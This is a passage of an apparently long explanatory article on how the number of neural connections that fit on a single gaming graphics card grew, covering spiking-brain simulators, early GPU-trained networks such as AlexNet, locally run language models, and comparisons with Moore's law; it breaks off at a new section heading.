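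A gigabyte also holds fewer connections of a spiking network than of a language model. NEST GPU stores each connection as the ID numbers of its source and target neurons, a weight, a delay and two further labels. The billion connections on the RTX 2080 Ti took up at most 11 bytes each, since they fitted in 11 GB. At 11 bytes each, about 3 billion connections would fit in the RTX 5090's 32 GB, compared with about 57 billion weights of a 4-bit language model. Golosio and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to build a network with 10 billion connections on a 40 GB A100.

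The RTX 4090's 2023 times are still the fastest for a single card in Senk and colleagues' comparison, published in a journal in 2026. The fastest system overall is a cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips, which simulates one second of biological time in 0.05 seconds.

### Regenerating connections instead of storing them

Mice have on the order of a trillion synapses. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), James Knight and Thomas Nowotny, who develop GeNN, estimate that a simulation typically needs at least 32 bits per synapse. A mouse-sized network would therefore take up at least 4 terabytes of memory.

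In *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, Knight and Nowotny (2020; journal publication 2021) simulated a model of the macaque visual cortex on one card without storing its connections. The model represents each of 32 cortical areas by a patch of one square millimetre, for a total of 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. At 32 bits each, the weights alone would fill 97 GB.

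The method works because nobody has measured these 24.2 billion synapses one by one. The model specifies groups of neurons and gives rules for connecting them, such as how many connections run from one group to another and how their strengths vary. An ordinary simulator applies the rules once, with the help of random numbers, and stores the result. Knight and Nowotny's program applies them again every time a neuron fires:

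1. It starts a random-number generator from a seed that belongs to the firing neuron.
2. It uses the generator's output to choose the target neurons and the strengths of the connections.
3. It adds each strength to the input of its target.
4. It discards the connections.

Computers calculate "random" numbers from a seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. The neuron therefore has the same targets and connection strengths each time it fires, even though the card doesn't store them between firings.

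The program doesn't have to consider every possible target either. Suppose a rule connects a neuron to each member of a group with probability p. For a random number u between 0 and 1, the distance to the next target is

ln(u) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

If p is 0.1 and the generator produces 0.5 and then 0.2, the distances are 7 and 16, so the first two targets are neurons 7 and 23. The card needs one random number per actual connection rather than one per possible connection.

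This method replaces memory traffic with arithmetic. Knight and Nowotny point out that it suits graphics cards because spiking simulations are often limited by memory bandwidth and leave much of the card's computing power unused. The card still stores the state of every neuron, but this takes far less memory than storing the synapses would, because there are nearly 6,000 times as many synapses as neurons.

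The idea came from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who used it in 2005 to simulate one second of a network with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses, about as many as in a human brain. The simulation took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. In *Supercomputer in your bedroom*, an announcement from Knight and Nowotny's university, Vowles (2021) writes that a modern graphics card has about 2,000 times the computing power that was available then.

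The macaque simulation took six minutes to set up. Simulating one second of biological time then took 7.7 minutes in the model's ground state, in which activity is low and steady, and 8.4 minutes in its resting state, in which activity resembles that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey. The simulation ran 462 to 504 times slower than real time.

In 2018, one rack of an IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer, with over 1,000 nodes, took about 12 minutes to simulate one biological second of the same model. The card was up to 35 percent faster, but the Blue Gene/Q was an old machine by then. In *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* (Borfitz, 2021), Knight said that the latest supercomputers have more memory per node and are much faster than both the card and the Blue Gene/Q. He estimated that the card used about a tenth of the energy of the newest supercomputer.

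A better comparison is with graphics cards that store the connections. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran the macaque model in its resting state on 32 V100 data-centre cards, which took about 15 seconds to simulate each biological second. That is 34 times as fast as Knight and Nowotny's single card, with 32 times as many cards. The cards and programs differ, and the 32 cards also had to exchange pulses, but regenerating the connections seems to have slowed each card only slightly.

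Nvidia's *Researchers Demo 'Almost-Unlimited Size' Brain Simulations Using GPUs* identifies the single card as a Titan RTX. Whether it counts as a consumer card is debatable. It fits in an ordinary desktop PC and uses the same chip design as the RTX 2080 Ti, but it has 24 GB of memory and cost $2,499, and Nvidia marketed it mainly to researchers, video editors and graphics artists.

The "almost unlimited size" in NVIDIA's title refers to memory, but simulation time still grows with the number of connections. A mouse-sized network has about 41 times as many synapses as the macaque model, so if its neurons fired at similar rates, a Titan RTX would need more than five hours to simulate each second of brain activity.

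### Networks that learn

Regeneration works only if a connection's strength never changes. Once a synapse learns, its strength depends on its history, and the original seed no longer produces the right value. The program would have to store the new strength, or at least the change, for every synapse that has learned. Trained artificial networks have the same problem, because no short rule reproduces their billions of learned weights. A wiring diagram measured from a real brain would also need storage, because its connections are not generated from a seed. If only some synapses learn, the program could store those and regenerate the rest.

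The macaque model's 24.2 billion connections are not comparable to the tens of billions of weights in a language model on a similar card, because it derives all its connections from a comparatively small set of rules and seeds. This goes much further than AlexNet's weight sharing.

For some questions, individual connection strengths hardly matter. Senk and colleagues describe a study of the Potjans-Diesmann network in which replacing every strength in a group with the group's average did not change the measures of how closely neurons fire together. A simulator can therefore pass the usual accuracy test without storing individual strengths. Senk and colleagues ask researchers to state when their simulator cannot store strengths that change, because such a simulator would be useless for studying learning.

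The fast results in the table come from networks with fixed connection strengths. NeuronGPU can also simulate a common learning rule, in which a synapse changes according to the timing of pulses on either side of it, but this requires extra work for every synapse that learns. Senk and colleagues expect learning to make even networks of the Potjans-Diesmann size slower than their comparison suggests, and write that slow learning processes cannot yet be studied in larger models. Golosio and colleagues (2025) mention a recent framework that can add and remove connections during a simulation on a single card.

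### Simulations on thousands of cards

To store every connection of a larger network, researchers spread it over many cards. Golosio and colleagues (2025) ran a randomly connected network on up to 1,024 A100 cards of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The largest version had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion connections, or about 2.5 billion connections per card. The computing centre's rules did not allow larger runs, so they tested bigger networks by having four cards build their share of the connections as if the rest of the machine were running too. This let them measure the memory and set-up time needed, but they did not simulate any pulses in these networks. From these tests they estimate that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion connections, about a tenth of those in the human cortex. They also project that JUPITER, a newer supercomputer in Germany, could reach 20 billion neurons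 and 100 trillion connections. Another project, the Digital Brain, has simulated up to 10 billion neurons on thousands of cards, but it does not store individual connections.

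## Artificial neural networks on gaming cards

Most of the spiking networks described above have fixed connections. Researchers who put artificial networks on gaming cards usually wanted to train them, so the card had to store every weight and change it many times. They began around 2005 with fewer than a million weights. People now run models with tens of billions of weights on a single gaming card, but data centres train those models.

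### Disguising a network as graphics

In 2005, programmers could make a graphics card do general arithmetic only by expressing the work as drawing operations. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, did this with a small network. They stored its weights as an image and wrote roughly twenty pixel shaders, which are short programs that normally calculate the colour of one pixel. A shader has no access to the results for neighbouring pixels, so adding up a unit's inputs took several passes over the data.

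The test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. The largest network had 1,000 units between its 784 inputs and 10 outputs, or about 794,000 weights. An ordinary program on a Pentium 4 processor trained on 89 images a second, so one pass through the training set took 11 minutes. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra was 3.3 times as fast and took less than three and a half minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the card's advantage, because Intel's optimised maths library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast. With only 200 units in the middle, the Pentium with Intel's library was faster than the card.

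A rival card, ATI's Radeon X800, trained a network seven times as fast as the ordinary program, but the finished network made about twice as many errors. The card calculated with 24-bit numbers, so rounding erased many of the small weight changes made during training. When the card ran an already trained network, its output was identical to the Pentium's.

Neural network researchers had built special hardware for decades. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that such projects typically end "in disaster", with expensive machines that are obsolete within a few years. A gaming card cost $200 to $500, and the next generation would run the same code faster.

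A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, did the same for networks with sliding filters. They turned each filter layer into one large multiplication of two tables, a method they called unrolling. For AlexNet's first layer, for example, the program copies the 363 values under the filter at each of the 3,025 positions into a row of a table, then multiplies that table by another that holds the 96 filters. The copying wastefully turns about 155,000 picture values into 1.1 million, but processors are very good at multiplying large tables.

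Unrolling, together with a fast maths library, made an ordinary processor 2.4 to 3 times as fast. The graphics card reached 3.1 to 4.1 times the original speed, so it was only about a third faster than the improved processor. The networks were also tiny. According to a summary by OpenGenus, a website for programmers, an example network in the paper has 133,780 weights, of which only 6,430 are in the filter layers.

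### Two networks on the GTX 280

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write ordinary code for its graphics cards. Two research groups then ran very different networks on the GTX 280, the 1 GB card from the 2009 spiking simulations.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) set out to build larger deep belief networks, which learn the patterns in their inputs one layer at a time, without labels. The published examples they found had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and theirs had 96 million, which they rounded to 100 million. At 32 bits each, the 96 million weights would take up 384 MB of the card's memory.

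Their main rule was to keep the weights on the card throughout training. On their machine, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic took only 0.5 percent of that time. Moving data between the card and the computer's main memory took the rest.

The speed-up depended on the shape of the network. For a single fully connected layer with 45 million weights, the card took 29 minutes to process a million examples, and a dual-core processor took 35 hours, or 73 times as long. For a layer with 0.6 million weights, the card was only 13 times as fast. The card was about 10 times as fast for networks in which each unit connects to one patch of the picture, because these need many small multiplications instead of a few large ones. The 96-million-weight network was of this kind, and Raina and colleagues estimated that the card cut the training time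 for a network of about that size from several weeks to around a day.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used a graphics card to train fully connected networks with back-propagation, the standard training method since the 1980s. They tested whether this approach had failed on MNIST only because nobody had trained a big enough network for long enough. Their five networks had 1.34 to 12.11 million weights. Before each pass through the training set, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped every digit, so a network almost never received the same image twice and could not simply memorise them.

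The largest network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35 percent. Its training took 114.5 hours on the graphics card, which did the network's calculations 40 times as fast as the processor in the same PC. The processor would have needed about six months.

The weights of this network take up only 48 MB, about a twentieth of the card's memory. The limit was time rather than memory, and much of that time probably went on moving weights. The program updated every weight after every image, at up to 5 billion updates a second. Reading and rewriting that many 32-bit weights takes at least 40 GB/s, and Raina and colleagues put the card's memory bandwidth at about 100 GB/s. Their own layer of 45 million weights ran at 26 billion connections a second by a similar count, partly because they updated the weights only once per 192 examples. Even the slower rate is more than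 five times what the experimental IBM machine with 566 processors reached in 1989.

Cireşan's network had an eighth as many weights as Raina's but mattered more, because people could check its results. Raina and colleagues reported running times and never tested what their largest network had learned. Cireşan and colleagues beat the best published error rates, 0.39 and 0.40 percent, on the most famous benchmark in the field. Both earlier results came from more complicated methods.

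The margin was only four digits out of 10,000, which could be luck, but it was surprising that such a simple method could compete at all. Many researchers thought that deep networks needed special tricks, such as training each layer separately first. Here the only new elements were a gaming card and many warped images of digits. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

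More results followed quickly, so luck is a poor explanation. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), the same group lowered the error rate to 0.31 percent by combining several networks. Ciresan, Meier and colleagues then moved filter networks to graphics cards in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They reported the best published results on two sets of object pictures and an error rate of 0.35 percent on MNIST.

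The group also won a 2011 contest in reading German traffic signs, with 99.46 percent correct, compared with 99.22 percent for the best of 32 people. In a 2012 interview with The Kurzweil Library, *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions*, the group's leader, Jürgen Schmidhuber, called graphics cards essential and said they gave a 50-fold speed-up. He also recalled a reviewer calling the work a "wake-up call to the machine learning community".

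### AlexNet

In 2012, AlexNet showed that the approach worked on ordinary photographs, not just MNIST's small, grey digits. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs with two GTX 580 gaming cards, and it won that year's ImageNet contest. Its five guesses per picture missed the right answer for 15.3 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

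Training took five to six days. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and they expected faster cards and larger datasets alone to improve the results. Each card had 3 GB of memory. At 32 bits each, the 60 million weights take up only 240 MB, or 4 percent of the cards' combined memory, but training needs far more memory than the weights alone.

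AlexNet had fewer weights than Raina's network of three years earlier, but nearly seven times as many connections because it shared weights. Its weights differed greatly in importance. Removing any one of its filter layers made the results worse, even though each layer held only about 1 percent of the weights or less.

The breakthrough of 2012 did not come from a sudden jump in the number of weights. *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers 139 systems from 1952 to 2021 and finds no such jump in any field in 2011 or 2012. Epoch AI suggests that neural networks had been improving steadily and overtook other methods around then. It admits that the evidence is weak, because its researchers chose the systems partly by their own sense of what was notable. But the evidence fits the history of the cards, which made training 10 to 70 times as fast. Researchers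 used much of that speed to train modest networks properly on more data.

### Networks too large for one card

Other researchers were meanwhile training much larger networks on many machines. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The network doesn't share weights, so it also has a billion weights. At 32 bits each, the weights alone fill 4 GB, more than either of AlexNet's cards had. Each copy of the network occupied 169 machines, and five copies trained at the same time on different images.

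The network learned from unlabeled frames of 10 million YouTube videos. Le and colleagues then found one unit that responded to human faces and distinguished them from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face".

They added that the human visual cortex still has a million times as many neurons and synapses. That seems too high for synapses, because a million times a billion is a quadrillion, about three times the number implied for the entire human cortex by Golosio and colleagues' estimate in the last section.

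Few laboratories had 1,000 machines to spare. Andrew Ng, who had worked on both Raina's network and Le's, joined a group that tried to do the same job with gaming cards. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes their cluster of 16 servers, which held 64 GTX 680 cards. Three of those servers, with 12 cards in total, could train a billion-weight network in a couple of days.

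The main difficulty in using several cards was communication between them. If every card holds a full copy of the network, as the processors did in Witbrock and Zagha's program, the network must fit on one card and the cards must exchange results. Sending a gigabyte over an ordinary office network took at least 8 seconds, while the calculations for one image took milliseconds.

They split the neural network across the cards instead. Each card stored the weights for one region of the picture and sent its neighbours only the unit outputs they needed. A much faster computer network, of the kind used in supercomputers, linked the servers.

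Coates and colleagues used all 64 cards to train a network of 11.2 billion weights in about three days. That is 175 million weights per card, which take up 0.7 GB of each card's 4 GB of memory. The units that responded best to faces, bodies and cats were less accurate than those in the group's smaller network of 1.8 billion weights. They suspected that networks as large as the 11.2-billion-weight one might need new algorithms.

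*Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) described a slightly larger network, with 15 billion weights, run on the supercomputers of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Memory and communication were a serious concern even on those machines.

A single gaming card can now do some of this work. By the rule of 16 bytes per weight, training Le's network of a billion weights would take 16 GB, leaving half the memory of an RTX 5090 for the units' outputs. Training 11.2 billion weights would take 179 GB, or at least six such cards. Running a network of that size without training it takes about 6 GB at 4 bits per weight, which a cheap gaming card has.

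### Running models that data centres have trained

Language models grew much faster than the memory of gaming cards. According to Epoch AI, their number of weights doubled about every year and a half until some point between 2016 and 2018, and every 4 to 8 months after that. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, which take up 350 GB at 16 bits each. The gaming card with the most memory that year had 24 GB.

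In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. The weights leaked onto the internet within days, and hobbyists were soon running 4-bit versions on home computers. Many companies have since published the weights of their models.

A model needs to be trained only once, in a data centre, and anyone can copy the published file. This helps owners of gaming cards, because an RTX 5090 can store 32 times as many weights at 4 bits each as it can train in full.

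In a 2025 analysis of models for home use, Epoch AI set the largest practical size at about 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. The calculation assumes 0.54 bytes per weight, which is typical of 4-bit models. It sets aside 7.1 GB for the cache of a text with 8,000 tokens and 2.1 GB for other software needs:

- RTX 4090: (24 − 7.1 − 2.1) / 0.54 = 27 billion weights
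- RTX 5090: (32 − 7.1 − 2.1) / 0.54 = 42 billion weights

The weakest assumption is the size of the cache, which works out at nearly 900 kilobytes per token, about nine times as much as for the 30-billion-weight mixture of experts in the AI bench's tests. At that model's 95 kilobytes per token, the cache for the same text would take up 0.8 GB, and the RTX 5090 could hold about 54 billion weights. Longer texts could lower the limit instead. Epoch AI notes that some models write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the cache would then take up 16 GB and leave room for only about 25 billion weights. The limit of 40 billion is therefore a reasonable middle value, but it depends heavily on the model's design and the length of the text.

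Developers seem to choose model sizes with such cards in mind. Epoch AI's list of candidate models begins in 2023 with models of 7 to 14 billion weights, such as Mistral 7B and Vicuna-13B. Google's Gemma 2, released in June 2024, has 27 billion weights, just within the limit for the RTX 4090. From September 2024, the list includes many models with 32 or 33 billion weights, but none larger.

Models of a given size also improved. Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on one gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warns that developers of small models may tune them to the tests.

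The table brings the record together. Coates and colleagues' cluster is there for comparison, and the other entries used one or two cards.

| Year | Network | Cards | Weights | Precision | Trained or only run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Steinkraus and colleagues | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 0.8 million | 32-bit | Trained |
| 2006 | Chellapilla and colleagues | One card | 0.13 million | – | Trained |
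| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | GTX 280, 1 GB | 96 million | Probably 32-bit | Trained |
| 2010 | Cireşan and colleagues | GTX 280, 1 GB | 12 million | 32-bit | Trained |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Two GTX 580s, 3 GB each | 60 million | 32-bit | Trained |
| 2013 | Coates and colleagues | 64 GTX 680s, 4 GB each | 11.2 billion | 32-bit | Trained |
| 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | RTX 4090, 24 GB | 27 billion | 4-bit | Only run |
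| 2025 | Qwen3 32B | RTX 5090, 32 GB | 33 billion | 4-bit | Only run |
| 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | RTX 5090, 32 GB | 35 billion | About 4-bit | Only run |

The number of connections rose from millions to billions because cards gained memory, connections were stored at lower precision, and the later entries are for running networks rather than training them. Only the added memory is a change in the hardware's capacity. The networks in the early entries were also much smaller than their cards could store.

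### The largest models on one card in late 2026

The RTX 5090 is still the gaming card with the most memory, so the size limit for a model that fits entirely on one card has barely changed since early 2025. The largest models in the 2026 home users' tests described earlier have 35 billion weights. Even a model with 70 billion weights can fit, since it would need about 26 GB at 3 bits per weight. Epoch AI left such cases out because extreme quantization tends to make the output noticeably worse.

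It is harder to find out which models people use most, because a program that runs at home leaves no public record. Most of the 2026 tests cited here used models from Alibaba's Qwen family with 27 to 35 billion weights, and the 35-billion-weight mixture of experts appears repeatedly. These few tests by enthusiasts may not represent what most people use, but the models suit the hardware well. They fill most of the memory on a 24 or 32 GB card, and the mixture of experts is also fast enough to use on a 16 GB card with some of its experts in main memory.

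A PC can run much larger networks if main memory holds some of the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, has 117 billion weights and uses about 5 billion of them per token. It takes up roughly 63 GB, so it fits in a PC with an RTX 5090 and 64 GB of main memory. A desktop PC's main memory typically supplies around 90 GB/s, so even if all the active weights had to be read from it, the model could produce up to about 33 tokens a second.

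Servers can hold larger models in main memory. In early 2025, KTransformers, an open-source program from researchers at Tsinghua University, ran the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on a server with a single 24 GB gaming card. The program kept most of the weights in about 380 GB of main memory, and the server's processors did the arithmetic for the model's experts.

As of late 2026, one gaming card can hold 35 to 55 billion weights in its own memory at 4 bits. This is a better measure of the card's capacity than the total of 671 billion, because the card held only a small part of that model and anyone could raise the total by buying more main memory.

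## How the growth compares with Moore's law

The GTX 280, on which Raina's and Cireşan's groups trained their networks, went on sale in June 2008. The RTX 5090 came out in January 2025, 16.6 years later. Each was the fastest gaming card with a single processor at its launch, so comparing them is a simple measure of how quickly the hardware improved. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, there would be 8.3 doublings in that time, or growth of about 315-fold.

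### Two gaming cards 16.6 years apart

The table uses Nvidia's published specifications and launch prices.

| | GTX 280 | RTX 5090 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.4 billion | 92.2 billion | 66× | 2.7 years |
| Memory | 1 GB | 32 GB | 32× | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 142 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 12.6× | 4.5 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 0.62 trillion FLOP/s | 104.8 trillion FLOP/s | 168× | 2.2 years |
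| Power | 236 W | 575 W | 2.4× | 13 years |
| Launch price | $649 | $1,999 | 3.1× | 10 years |

Nothing in the table grew 315-fold, not even the number of transistors. Memory grew half as much as the number of transistors, and bandwidth grew less than half as much as memory.

Nvidia advertised the GTX 280 at 933 billion operations per second, which assumes that each core performs an extra multiplication alongside every multiply-and-add. Neural networks have little use for the extra multiplication, so the figure used here excludes it. Without it, the card's 240 cores each do two operations 1.296 billion times a second, or 622 billion operations per second in total. Using the advertised figure would make the doubling time 2.4 years instead of 2.2.

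The RTX 5090's chip is only 30 percent larger than the GTX 280's, so most of the extra transistors came from packing about 50 times as many into each square millimetre. That density doubled every 2.9 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues write that Nvidia's chips often approach the size limit of the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon, so its newest data-centre processors join two chips. One of these, the B200 from 2024, has 208 billion transistors. From the GTX 280 to the B200, the doubling time for the number of transistors is a little over two years.

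Memory improved entirely through better memory chips. Both cards have 16 chips, connected to the processor by 512 data lines. Each chip holds 64 MB on the GTX 280 and 2 GB on the RTX 5090. Each data line carried 2.2 billion bits a second in 2008 and carries 28 billion now.

Because memory size grew faster than bandwidth, reading a card's entire memory now takes longer. The GTX 280 could read all of its memory 142 times a second, while the RTX 5090 can do so only 56 times. A dense network that fills the RTX 5090's memory is far larger than one that fills the GTX 280's, but the newer card can read through its network less than half as often.

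Adjusted for inflation, the launch price roughly doubled. Per unadjusted dollar of launch price, 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.9 years and memory every 4.9 years.

### How many connections fit

If each connection takes one 32-bit weight and no memory is set aside for working data, the GTX 280 could hold 250 million connections and the RTX 5090 can hold 8 billion. At this constant precision, the number of connections that fit on a top gaming card doubled every 3.3 years, much more slowly than Moore's law predicts. If the number had kept pace with Moore's law, the RTX 5090 would hold 79 billion connections and need 315 GB of memory.

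Lower precision makes up most of the difference. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 32 halves its size three times, so the RTX 5090 can hold 64 billion weights, 256 times as many as the GTX 280 could hold at 32 bits. That is eight doublings in 16.6 years, or one every 2.1 years. A more realistic figure of 57 billion weights, allowing for the scaling factors in 4-bit files, also gives 2.1 years.

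The popular idea that the number of connections a graphics card can simulate keeps pace with Moore's law is nearly right, but three of the eight doublings came from quantization rather than larger memories. The GTX 280 had room for 2 billion 4-bit weights in 2008, but there was not yet a way to make large networks work well at that precision, and the card had no circuits that could calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. The doubling time of 3.3 years is therefore the better measure of how graphics card memory improved.

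Quantization can add only two more doublings, from 4 bits per weight to 2 and then to 1, because a separately stored weight takes up at least one bit unless the file is compressible. Even if one-bit networks worked perfectly, those two doublings would equal only 6.6 years of memory growth at the past rate.

Weights with even fewer bits may not work that well, since models already lose accuracy much below 4 bits. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released a language model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, but it has just 2 billion weights, and the researchers had to train it with those restricted weights from the start. Del Sozzo and colleagues call it "implausible from both physical and functional perspectives" that the number of bits can keep falling. Once the number of bits stops falling, the number of connections can grow only as fast as memory does.

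### How the answer depends on the endpoints

Many people would instead measure the growth by comparing actual networks from different years. These comparisons give widely varying results. The table includes some of them, using the networks and estimates from earlier sections.

| Start | End | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 0.8 million trained (2005) | 40 billion run (2025) | 50,000× | 1.3 years |
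| Raina and colleagues, 100 million trained (2009) | 40 billion run (2025) | 400× | 1.9 years |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 12 million trained (2010) | 40 billion run (2025) | 3,300× | 1.3 years |
| Raina and colleagues, 100 million trained (2009) | 2 billion trainable (2025) | 20× | 3.7 years |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 12 million trained (2010) | 2 billion trainable (2025) | 165× | 2.0 years |
| Spiking network, 50 million stored (2009) | Spiking network, 1 billion stored (2020) | 20× | 2.5 years |

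Raina's and Cireşan's groups used the same model of card, yet the two starting points give 1.9 and 1.3 years for the growth to 40 billion. Breaking the growth into doublings explains the difference:

| Source of growth | From Raina's network | From Cireşan's network |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the GTX 280's memory | 1.3 doublings | 4.4 doublings |
| More memory | 5 | 5 |
| Lower precision | 3 | 3 |
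| Memory set aside on the RTX 5090 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total | 8.6 | 11.7 |

Cireşan's network filled only a twentieth of the memory on its GTX 280, so over a third of the apparent growth since then comes from using memory that the card already had. Raina's network is a better starting point because it filled more of its card's memory, but it could have been 2.5 times as large if the card had stored only weights.

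Both comparisons also start with a network that was trained on a gaming card and end with networks that a gaming card can run but not train. From the 100 million weights that Raina trained to the 2 billion that an RTX 5090 can train in full, the number of weights doubled every 3.7 years. It grew more slowly than memory because modern training needs more bytes per weight. Starting from Cireşan's network instead gives a doubling time of 2.0 years, which matches Moore's law only because that network was so small.

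The endpoint affects the doubling time less. Under the different assumptions described earlier, Epoch AI's figure of 40 billion could be from about 25 to 54 billion. Measured from Cireşan's network, the doubling time is 1.4 years with the lowest figure and 1.2 years with the highest, because a factor of two is only one doubling out of about twelve.

Spiking networks provide a comparison without 4-bit weights. The number of connections stored on a single gaming card grew from 50 million in 2009 to 1 billion in 2020, doubling every 2.5 years. The two simulators stored different information with each connection, and either card might have been able to hold more. Using Knight and Nowotny's 24.2 billion connections from 2021 would shorten the doubling time to 1.3 years, but their card regenerated those connections instead of storing them.

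Even the memory of top gaming cards has not grown steadily. It doubled every 2.7 years from the GTX 280 to the RTX 3090, which had 24 GB in September 2020. It then grew by only a third by the RTX 5090, a pace at which doubling takes about ten years. The end date therefore affects the doubling time more than the start date does. Over the whole period to the RTX 5090, starting with the GeForce 8800 GTX, which had 768 MB in 2006, hardly changes the doubling time, which becomes 3.4 years.

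### Studies of many cards

A trend fitted to hundreds of cards depends much less on the first and last cards. In 2022, Epoch AI published a trend fitted to 470 graphics processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Its researchers merged two existing datasets, removed duplicates, and dropped processors from before 2006, which predate general-purpose computing on graphics cards and whose speeds they could not check.

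A constant doubling time appears as a straight line when the logarithm of 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar is plotted against release date. The line fitted to the graphics cards rose by 0.122 a year in base-10 logarithms, so FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years and grew tenfold in a little over eight years. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 2.24 to 2.72 years, which excludes the two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

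Subsets of the data gave different rates:

- For 26 processors that machine-learning researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. The interval, 1.54 to 3.13 years, is wide enough to include both Moore's law and the overall trend.
- For the 57 processors that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in their month of release, it was 2.95 years.
- For speed alone, without dividing by price, it was 2.31 years across the whole dataset.

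Epoch AI suspects that the trend is faster among machine-learning processors partly because laboratories have bought more expensive cards over time. Its best estimate of the doubling time was about 2.5 years, and it considered anything below two years or above three implausible. The GTX 280 and RTX 5090 give 2.9 years for the same measure, near the slow end of that range. The launch price tripled between these two cards, and flagship cards are rarely the best value.

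The study covers arithmetic but not memory, so it cannot show how many connections fit on a card. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured both arithmetic and memory for 102 Nvidia data-centre cards released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted the same kind of exponential trend twice, first to all the cards and then to the fastest card of each year for which they could find a price.

| Measure | All cards | Fastest card each year |
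|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 1.67 years | about 1.5 years |
| Memory size | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power | 15 years | 8.45 years |

As on the gaming cards, arithmetic speed grew clearly faster than Moore's law and memory size grew more slowly. Across all 102 cards, memory size doubled almost exactly as often as it did between the GTX 280 and the RTX 5090. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two kinds of card use different memory.

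Since 2016, Nvidia's main data-centre cards have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips and connects them to the processor through a very wide interface. The first of these cards had less memory than the previous generation but more than twice the bandwidth, 732 GB/s compared with 333. Gaming cards still use GDDR memory, which is cheaper. Among the data-centre cards with GDDR, memory size grew by about 18 percent a year, doubling about every four years, and bandwidth grew by about 13 percent a year, doubling in nearly six years.

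Part of the faster growth on gaming cards comes from their low starting point. In 2008, Nvidia also sold the GTX 280's chip on a professional card, the Tesla C1060, with 4 GB of memory. Today it sells the RTX 5090's chip on a professional card with 96 GB. Between these two professional cards, memory doubled every 3.7 years. Nvidia could have fitted more memory to either gaming card, so the amount on a gaming card is partly a business decision.

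The price of memory also fell much more slowly than the price of arithmetic. Across the data-centre cards, memory per dollar grew by 9 percent a year, doubling about every eight years. This figure is less reliable than the others, because data-centre customers often negotiate private prices and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave out about a third of the cards.

In later studies of machine-learning hardware, Epoch AI found that 16-bit arithmetic speed rose by 36 percent a year, doubling about every 2.3 years, compared with 62 percent a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years in Del Sozzo and colleagues' results. Epoch AI included a wider range of devices and counted tensor cores separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues used the tensor cores' speed for any card that had them, arguing that both kinds of core compete for the same space on the chip.

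Their method suits neural networks, which run on whichever cores are faster. But it also counts the introduction of tensor cores, a new kind of circuit, as part of a steady trend. Nvidia can keep improving these cores, but the gain from introducing them happens only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and tensor cores together raised the 16-bit speed of the fastest cards about tenfold, accounting for 3.3 of the nearly 14 doublings between 2007 and 2025. Without that gain, the doubling time would be about 1.7 years instead of 1.32.

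Both groups also used peak speeds from specifications, which real programs rarely reach. For the fastest data-centre cards, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew 30 percent a year relative to memory bandwidth, so the speed of programs that read a lot of memory per calculation rose much less than peak speed.

### The end of Dennard scaling

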